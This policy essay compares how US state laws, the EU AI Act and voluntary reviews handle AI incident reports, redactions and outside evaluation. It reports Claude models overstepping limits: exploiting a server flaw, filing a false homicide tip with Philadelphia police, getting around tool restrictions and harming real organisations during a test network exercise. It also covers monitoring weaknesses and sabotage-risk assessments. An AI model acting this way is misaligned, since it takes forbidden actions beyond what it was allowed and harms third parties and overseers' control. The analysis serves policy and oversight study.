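A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act requires the reporting form to cover four things:

- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
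- whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model

This list omits the model version and covers the deployment context with only a single question about internal use. The failure narrative could be two sentences long. The list is a minimum, so the Office of Emergency Services could ask for more, and a developer may amend its report as it learns more. But a developer in the electricity case could meet the Act's minimum without naming release 3.2.1 or mentioning that a clerk was supposed to approve every order.

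These short reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request state documents. On its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which leads to its reporting portal, Cal OES invites both developers and members of the public to file confidentially. The exemption covers both kinds of report, so a journalist could not use a records request to see what members of the public had told the state.

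California's constitution requires the legislature to explain why it is limiting access to public records. Its reason for limiting access to the incident reports was that they may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The legislature did not mention trade secrets in this explanation, although they appear elsewhere in the Act.

Public safety is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack that still works, but a poor reason to withhold the date of an incident or an account of a fault that the developer repaired a year ago. California's exemption covers all of these and, unlike Canada's rule for drug trials, has no end date. Nobody has to check whether releasing a particular report would endanger anyone, because the legislature exempted every report in advance.

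A blanket exemption lets a new office start work without redaction specialists, and developers know in advance that their reports will be confidential. But it saves little redaction work if the reports are a few paragraphs long and only a handful of incidents meet the definition each year.

The Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. All four factors are reasons to withhold information, and the Act does not require officials to weigh them against the benefit of letting legislators see how a model failed. CalMatters notes that even legislators may receive reports with alleged trade secrets removed.

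### What the yearly summary can show

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, gives that day as the first due date. The list has a space for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read the yearly reports.

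The Act does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated". CalMatters expects the summary to hide which models were involved, and this seems the more likely interpretation because "aggregated" suggests totals, not separate cases. However, "anonymized" could mean that only people's names are removed, which would leave the company and the model named. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

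| Detail | What could survive in the summary |
|---|---|
| Model version | Almost certainly nothing, since it would identify the developer, and the form need not ask for it |
| Deployment context | Perhaps the number of incidents that involved internal use |
| Failure narrative | Perhaps the number of incidents of each legal type, or a general remark about causes |

The first summary might therefore say that the office reviewed three incidents, two involving deception and one involving loss of control, and that one of the three happened during internal use. A legislator could learn from this that the problem exists, but another company running the same model could not learn that it had a problem to fix.

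Anonymity will also be difficult to achieve with so few companies. For patients, the EMA recommends a risk of identification of no more than 0.09. Suppose that eight developers train frontier models, and that the summary says only that one of them had an incident:

risk of identification = 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125

That already exceeds the EMA's limit, before the summary gives any detail about the event. If the office protected companies' anonymity as strictly as the EMA protects patients' anonymity, it could publish almost nothing. But a developer has a weaker claim to anonymity than a patient who had a bad reaction to a drug. Unlike the patient, the developer had a choice about releasing the model, and it sells the model to people who need to know about its faults.

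*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as meant to produce evidence about AI risks on which to base later policy. It urges California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The same reasoning supports publishing at least the details that pose no danger, because researchers outside government also produce evidence that policymakers use.

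### Redactions in safety documents

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and it requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The transparency report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

The public can therefore see some of the deployment context for every frontier model in advance. A transparency report on Calder 3 might say that a person should approve any action affecting someone's electricity supply. But readers could not learn from the state that a customer had ignored this restriction.

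Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the original text for five years and describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as they can without revealing the redacted information.

The EMA examines companies' reasons for commercial redactions without publishing them, while California makes developers publish their reasons but does not require anyone to examine them. Requiring both examination and publication would be better. The EMA rejected many proposed redactions, so a rule that lets companies decide for themselves what to redact probably allows many weak claims through.

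Keeping the original for five years is useful only if someone can ask for it, and SB 53 does not give the attorney general an explicit right to inspect it on request. The attorney general might obtain the original by suing a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The legislature dropped the audits before passing the Act.

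### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally Senate Bill 315) use the same four kinds of incident as California's law and require the same basic account, so neither requires a developer to name the model version.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
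|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Can the public request a report? | No | No | No |
| Trade secrets and security when officials share a report | Must strongly consider | May consider | Must strongly consider |
| First yearly summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Officials get an earlier but less complete report under the shorter deadline, since a developer may not know the cause of an incident after three days. This would be a reason to withhold a suspected cause temporarily, but it does not explain why New York should keep the rest of the report confidential permanently.

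The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also exempts from disclosure any copies of a report that the state's AI office sends to other government bodies. Without this rule, a journalist might have tried to get the report from one of those bodies. New York's yearly summary has a slightly wider scope than California's, because the office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, unless doing so would reveal trade secrets or create a security risk.

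A more important clause in the RAISE Act lets the office consider additional publication requirements, including for information gathered after a critical safety incident. The reports would remain exempt, but the office could perhaps require a developer to publish its own account, with the model version and the type of customer, after repairing the fault. New York could therefore try a more open system without passing another law. However, the clause only lets the office consider such requirements, and a developer would probably challenge a demanding one in court.

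Illinois comes closest to having someone check redactions. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to review its compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, including the rule that limits redactions. The auditor may read the unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and without taking notes, much as GSK restricted the Study 329 team.

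The audit would not cover the separate section on incident reports, though an auditor could check whether the developer followed the incident-handling procedures in its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The attorney general receives the same redacted copy, so the state relies on the auditor to notice if the developer has redacted too much.

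### A federal system could replace state reports

All three states let a developer follow a federal reporting system instead, if the state has formally recognised it as equivalent or stricter. The federal system would not have to send reports to the state, but New York requires developers to send copies to its office at the same time. Illinois recognises only federal systems that also require outside audits. California has neither condition, so its office could have fewer incidents to summarise.

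Equivalence depends on what developers have to report, and none of the laws sets a minimum for what must be published. If Congress created a public database, the public could see incidents that a state now keeps confidential, but if the database were classified, even state officials might lose access.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that several organisations have called for a national database of AI incidents, including the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Its director of US policy, Caroline Jeanmarie, suggested mandatory reports for deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reports for near misses. The stated purpose was to let companies and the government learn from one another, which could be done without publishing the reports.

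Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thought that a broad reporting requirement would burden developers and produce information of little use. He preferred a narrow focus on critical incidents and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company that had taken part in safety monitoring and made improvements could cite this in court as evidence that it had acted reasonably.

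Both could be right, depending on the company. Records of prompt repairs would help a careful developer defend itself, but records showing that a developer had read about a fault elsewhere and had not fixed it would hurt that developer. The second effect is an argument for the database, but it also means that companies with poor records have the most to gain from keeping reports confidential.

### Should trade secrets give way to the public interest?

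In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Lawfare, 2025), Hattingh examined draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. All four bills let developers redact trade secrets from published safety documents. Hattingh accepted that companies have valuable secrets but argued that the drafts protected them too completely.

Trade secrets could include training data, system prompts, testing methods and even knowledge of what does not work. An incident narrative consists largely of that last kind of knowledge, so a developer could claim protection for an account that would help other companies avoid the same failure.

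Hattingh proposed two changes. Under the first, a developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information that people need to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact the information for another reason, such as security. The second would set up a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would submit its redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general, who would evaluate them. The developer could then respond or suggest another way to disclose the substance of the redacted information before publishing the revised version.

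Both ideas have precedents. The EMA applies a public-interest test to redactions, and Hattingh cites a California law that excludes some health and safety data from trade secret protection. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public ask the government to challenge a company's secrecy claim.

#### The constitutional argument

Hattingh's more urgent reason for acting early comes from the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. US courts treat trade secrets as property. If a law forces a company to publish a trade secret, the secret loses its competitive value, and the company may argue that the government has taken its property.

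The argument's success depends largely on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. It held that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the agency was promising secrecy, but not if Monsanto had submitted it later, under a law that no longer made this promise.

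In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and struck down a law that would have let a state publish tobacco products' ingredients where this could reduce health risks. Nobody had explicitly promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court thought the company could expect it because American law had long allowed tobacco companies to keep ingredients secret.

Hattingh feared that AI laws without a public-interest exception would create the same expectation and so make stricter laws harder to pass later. California, New York and Illinois later adopted laws without the exception. Illinois kept the outside audit, but none of the three adopted state review of each redaction.

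Hattingh's argument is about safety documents, but it may apply even more strongly to incident reports. A developer that files a report in 2026 knows that the public cannot request it. If California later decided to publish old reports, the developer could argue that, like Monsanto, it had submitted the information under a promise of secrecy. Tesla successfully used a similar reliance argument against the Post. Reports filed after a change in the law would be easier to publish, because developers would know the terms when they filed.

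New York is in a better position because its law gives developers notice that the office may add publication requirements. California could reduce the problem by announcing soon that reports filed after a certain date will become public, with exceptions for real secrets and security risks.

#### Objections to the exception

Under the proposed wording, a developer may not know in advance what a court would consider necessary to keep the public "reasonably informed", and disclosing too much could permanently destroy a valuable secret. Letting the attorney general review disputed passages before publication would reduce this risk, so the two proposals work better together.

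A developer that knows a detailed description of a safety test might become public could also describe the test vaguely from the start. Hattingh treats this freedom as a reason the exception would not burden companies, but it could equally defeat the exception's purpose. The problem is smaller for incident reports if the form requires specific details, because a vague answer to "which release was running?" would be obviously incomplete.

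The constitutional danger may also be less serious than Hattingh suggests. The legislature can change an exemption from public records requests, and a court might not treat it as a promise about the distant future. Many incident reports will contain no trade secret, so disclosing them would take no property. As Hattingh acknowledges, the state can pay compensation when disclosure is a taking, and it could present disclosure as a condition of a benefit such as registration.

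These objections justify careful drafting but not the present rules, which put a company's commercial interest first however important the information is to safety. For incident reports, it might be enough to have a narrower exception that prevents developers from using trade secrecy to withhold the model version, the type of use or a plain account of what the system did.

### What the EU requires

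The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition of a reportable event. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

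Serious harm to one person is enough to make an incident reportable under the EU AI Act, which has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. However, the Act's definition mainly covers harm that has already happened, so an incident in which a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone might be reportable in California but not in the EU.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the safe operation of the electricity supply, to report incidents to the national authority where they occurred. That authority must then notify the European Commission. Providers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents. The Commission published draft guidance on these duties, with a reporting template,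 in September 2025.

In the invented case, the patient's injury could meet the definition of a serious incident. The power came back within 30 hours, so the disruption was not irreversible and the 15-day deadline would apply. It is less clear whether the billing agent would count as a high-risk system. Its provider might call it office software, while the regulator could point out that it was able to cut off people's electricity.

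Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, part of the Commission, without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 asks signatories to identify the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. The Commission should therefore receive fuller reports from signatories than California's form requires.

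The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under that proposal, they would start by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 would have little practical effect until they apply.

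Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain under the Act. They must protect trade secrets, confidential business information, source code, investigations and public security. These duties do not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. A regulator could therefore tell other electricity suppliers about release 3.2.1 without publishing the developer's full report.

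### Could someone request a report from the Commission?

Unlike the American state laws, Article 78 does not exempt incident reports as a class from public requests. It is therefore unclear whether someone could obtain one under Regulation 1049/2001, the access-to-documents law that researchers used to get trial reports from the EMA. The answer below is an analysis of how the two laws fit together, which is not settled.

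The regulation covers documents that an EU institution holds, including those it received from others. It would therefore apply to a report that the provider of a general-purpose model sent to the AI Office, and to a notification that a national authority passed on to the Commission. A report held only by a national authority would fall under that country's own law.

A developer would probably argue that Article 78 is the more specific rule and makes the report confidential. The Commission could reply that Article 78 requires officials to respect confidentiality in accordance with EU law, which includes the right of access. The article also protects particular kinds of information, such as trade secrets, and a report can contain these without being entirely confidential.

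The Commission could instead rely on a general presumption of confidentiality, which EU courts have accepted for some types of investigation file. Under the 2020 rulings on drug and veterinary reports, it would not have to do so. If it chose to examine the report, it would have to consider releasing the parts that no exception covered.

| Detail | Exceptions most likely to apply | Probable result if the Commission examines the report |
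|---|---|---|
| Model version | Commercial interests | Release if customers can already see the version |
| Deployment context | Commercial interests; personal privacy | Release of the type of use, perhaps without the customer's name |
| Failure narrative | Investigations; public security; commercial interests | Little during an investigation, more once it has ended |

The exceptions for commercial interests and investigations do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but those for public security and privacy apply regardless. A general appeal to openness would probably not be enough to show such an interest, but a hospital or electricity supplier running the same release could identify a specific risk that the information would help it avoid.

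If a national authority had sent the document, its government could ask the Commission not to release it without the government's agreement, but would have to justify any refusal under the regulation's exceptions. A request made in the week after an incident would meet the strongest objections, because investigators might still be collecting evidence and attackers might still be able to exploit the fault. The same request would have a better chance a year later, because the Commission would find it harder to explain how releasing the version number and a short account of a repaired fault could still do harm.

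## Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures and METR's review

Under the American state laws, the public will mostly learn about an AI developer's incidents when the developer or an affected organisation decides to talk about them. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of its models' misbehaviour. Eleven days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of part of a longer Anthropic report on risk, having read passages that were not available to the public.

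### What Anthropic published on 9 October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude took on real websites and systems during tests and the company's own work. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

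In most of these, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls "persistence." The invented billing agent failed the same way when it sent disconnection orders without a clerk's approval.

The tasks were ordinary. A summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. Anthropic thought clearer instructions about permitted targets and actions might have prevented some failures, but acknowledged that people give Claude vague tasks every day. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

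| Field | What Anthropic disclosed | What it left out or left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A model name, at least for the Philadelphia case below | A name alone does not identify the instructions and tools in use |
| Deployment context | Evaluations and internal use; the kinds of task; that some websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies | The names of the organisations |
| Failure narrative | The four kinds of action, with examples, and persistence as the common pattern | Some of the detail about each case |

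Anthropic said it left out the names because publishing them could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because the organisations had asked it not to. It shortened its accounts of the cases for the same reasons.

The security reason for confidentiality is strong where Claude exploited a flaw that someone else could still use. It is weaker for a public form that worked as intended, since anyone can fill one in. The organisations did not choose to take part in a test of Claude, so their wishes deserve some weight. But a government agency has a weaker claim to anonymity than a patient, and its request for silence may protect officials from awkward questions.

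Keeping the affected organisations anonymous also helps Anthropic, whether or not the company intended it to. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and a journalist who doesn't know which organisations were affected can't ask them whether they agree. Some officials could compare Anthropic's account with their own records, because the company notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

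### The false tip in Philadelphia

One organisation, the Philadelphia Police Department, did speak publicly. Its website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com collects tips on open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On this site, the model filled in the form, saying it might know something about one of the murders.

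| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip |
| After 18 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police issue a statement |

The date of discovery is the least certain. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) repeats a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took over two months to notice. The date of notification comes from the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. If both dates are right, the police went 81 days without being told about the tip, and at most 19 of those days came after Anthropic had found it.

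Most of the delay therefore came from a failure of monitoring. A law like California's, which gives developers a fixed number of days to report an incident after discovering it, would not have shortened that part of the delay. California's law would probably not have applied anyway, because the tip injured nobody.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached the department. They complained that Anthropic had taken months to inform them. They also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

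The police department's records support Anthropic's claim of minimal impact in this case, but the public could learn that only because the department identified itself. Fortune reports that Claude also submitted forms to another government website, which Anthropic did not name, so outsiders cannot make the same check there.

The case also shows that some fields depend on the developer. The police could say when the tip arrived, which site received it and what happened to it afterwards, but they could not tell from a web form which model had written it. Mitchell told readers a day later that the model was unknown, although Anthropic had already named it. An organisation harmed by an AI system can often supply part of the deployment context and the narrative, but it usually needs the developer to supply the model version.

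### Fuller accounts of more serious incidents

Anthropic considered the October cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. Yet it published more about one of those earlier incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5, than about the October cases. Its September assessment included the transcript so that other researchers could build on its analysis. Anthropic had altered the transcript to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation, and found that the model still took offensive actions.

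Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, is also more specific. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to generally released models. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

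Those two numbers give a rate of about one in five attempts, which readers cannot calculate from the October report's list of categories. The rate isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary customers, whose tasks and safeguards differ.

AISI published its own report on this incident on 4 August, before Anthropic disclosed it, and published a further investigation alongside Anthropic's post. A developer is less able to choose a favourable account when the organisation that ran the model also has the records and is willing to publish them.

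The amount of detail therefore doesn't depend on how serious the incidents were. Anthropic's stated reasons for saying less in October concern the affected organisations, and the fuller accounts show that the company can publish a detailed account of a failure when it decides nothing prevents it from doing so.

### What METR saw that the public did not

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a long section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It kept a fuller version for internal use, which it also gave to METR.

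METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) put less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

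Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. The withheld examples may have contained details that would help someone evade monitoring, which would be a good reason to keep those details secret. Anthropic could still have corrected the impression by saying in general terms that its monitoring had missed certain kinds of behaviour.

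The reviewers worked only from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could compare the public and internal versions, but they could not search Anthropic's logs for examples that neither version included.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither, and that METR changed no conclusions after receiving the company's comments. Their statement shows that Anthropic allowed an unwelcome finding to be published. But it concerns only METR's review, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic was entitled to withhold the examples from its own report.

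Anthropic engaged METR, so the company under review chose its reviewer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard allows an evaluator to accept a fee as long as it does not depend on the company. METR asks the public for donations as another source of money, but it relies on AI companies for access to the material it reviews.

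### When METR judged the redactions themselves

In an earlier review, METR did give its opinion on redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including the five passages it planned to remove from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions.

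METR asked what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were accurate, whether the company had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four redacted passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety.

METR accepted all five. It noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and it would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. It thought that disclosing any of the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but thought the company could publish some information from one passage with little harm.

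The EMA accepted only 24% of commercial redactions in its first year, but that does not mean METR was lenient. Drug companies were proposing cuts to documents they had to publish, whereas Anthropic wrote its own report and could leave secrets out from the start. The EMA also makes companies show in a justification table how release would cause harm, while METR weighed the downside for Anthropic against the benefit to the public. A harmless but unimportant sentence could therefore be redacted under METR's test but not under the EMA's.

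Information missing from the report was a bigger problem than the five redactions. Anthropic told METR privately about methodological problems in one of its experiments, which measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The true score was probably lower than the report suggested. The correction made the model look slightly safer, but it also made METR more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

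METR published that correction, which readers of Anthropic's report could not have known was missing because omissions, unlike redactions, leave no mark in the text. METR approved the five redactions but said it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out each piece of private information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) gave Anthropic credit for disclosing problems voluntarily, on the condition that it had not silently left out the worst ones, which a review of redactions cannot establish.

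| METR review | What METR could see | What became of the confidential material |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, first sabotage report | Drafts with and without redactions | METR judged the redactions by the same four questions |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and answers to questions | METR accepted all five redactions, with a reservation about one |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Internal risk report only | Withheld examples lowered METR's view of the monitoring |
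| 5 November 2026, AI research | Private report and extensive other data | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

A reviewer can also persuade a company to change its text. After reviewing another section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public report. It published both versions of its review and explained what had changed during the discussion.

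### More access, and more redaction

On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

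Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the withheld material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, a form of tiered access run by the company instead of a regulator.

The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

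That harm is more specific than embarrassment, and it is plausible for research methods. The argument is also partly about safety, if one thinks faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. But it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest in staying ahead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. The argument would rarely apply to an incident report, since learning that an agent sent a form without permission doesn't help a competitor build better models.

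METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any important finding depended on the missing text. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they would not if the redactions were secret. That trust matters because, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

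METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August report showed that the public summary was misleading. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

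The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but many readers would have imagined a lower number. Anthropic said privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which makes the public wording easier to defend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning level.

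### What a private reviewer cannot force

| | EMA | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The law | The company |
| Can the reviewer reject a redaction? | Yes, for commercial information | No, but it can criticise the redaction |
| What if they disagree? | The company must go to court to stop publication | The text stays secret |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | No, if it wants to sell the drug in the EU | Yes |

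METR's influence comes from its reputation and from Anthropic's wish to be believed. METR can refuse to endorse a claim, announce that a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, or stop taking part. Any of these would embarrass a company that had promised outside scrutiny, but would not make the withheld text public. A company that cared less about METR's opinion could ignore all three.

The terms can also vary between agreements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could redact their information or leave without METR announcing it, but they had no right to approve the report. Anthropic did have a veto over the October misalignment review. Readers can tell that it chose not to use the veto only because the review was published. If a company vetoes a review and the reviewer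 must stay silent about it, the public will not know to ask about it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

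The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor as Anthropic could dismiss METR. The social ties are a reason for caution, but METR's published findings suggest that it does more than approve what Anthropic writes. It criticized the company's evidence in May, its monitoring in October and its wording in November.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by employing or appointing specialists like METR's to read the full incident report, then deciding on each redaction itself. This would address the shortage of technical expertise that Ezell and colleagues feared at public authorities, without letting the developer make the final decision.

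### What companies tell their investors

Companies choose whether to publish voluntary reports, but securities law requires those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the disclosure duty captures harm from AI.

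The team collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provided or deployed the systems involved. Two Claude models sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. The team could compare the company's filings from before and after the incident in 1,901 cases.

| When the filings covered the incident's type of risk | Incidents | Share |
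|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies' filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. According to the researchers, companies include a harm in their filings when it may cost them money through lawsuits or lost customers.

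Companies reported the incident itself, rather than just the type of risk, in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). In another 23, they revised a warning to mention something specific to the incident. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that such a risk had already occurred. An investor reading a typical filing would learn that AI can fail, but not which model had failed, where or how.

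The matching was generous, so the true coverage is probably lower than half. But the result also depends on how broadly one defines a type of risk. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of incidents missing from the filings falls to 42%, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Coverage has improved under the original method, with the missing share falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

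A human coder agreed closely with the main AI coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, though the models could still have made errors on others. The incident databases over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. Allmendinger and colleagues also could not observe what each incident cost, so they can't tell whether a company left out a harm because it cost little or concealed one that cost a lot.

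The largest gap is that only registered companies have to file with the SEC, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved none. The study's sample excludes privately held developers, including OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It also excludes Anthropic. Even if Anthropic had been filing with the SEC in July, a false tip that a police website marked as spam would hardly have mattered to a reasonable investor.

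## Withholding for security or for candour: software flaws and aviation

Anthropic left the names of affected organisations out of its October 2026 report because of security and those organisations' wishes. It did not claim a trade secret. People in software security and aviation have withheld information for similar reasons for decades. Security researchers wait to publish the details of a flaw until users have had time to protect themselves. NASA collects American pilots' reports of mistakes and publishes much of their content, but never reveals who wrote them.

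### How a software flaw becomes public

Researchers who find a flaw in another organisation's software usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines as telling the public only after telling the software's maker. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the maker writes a patch to fix it, and one of them then publishes the details.

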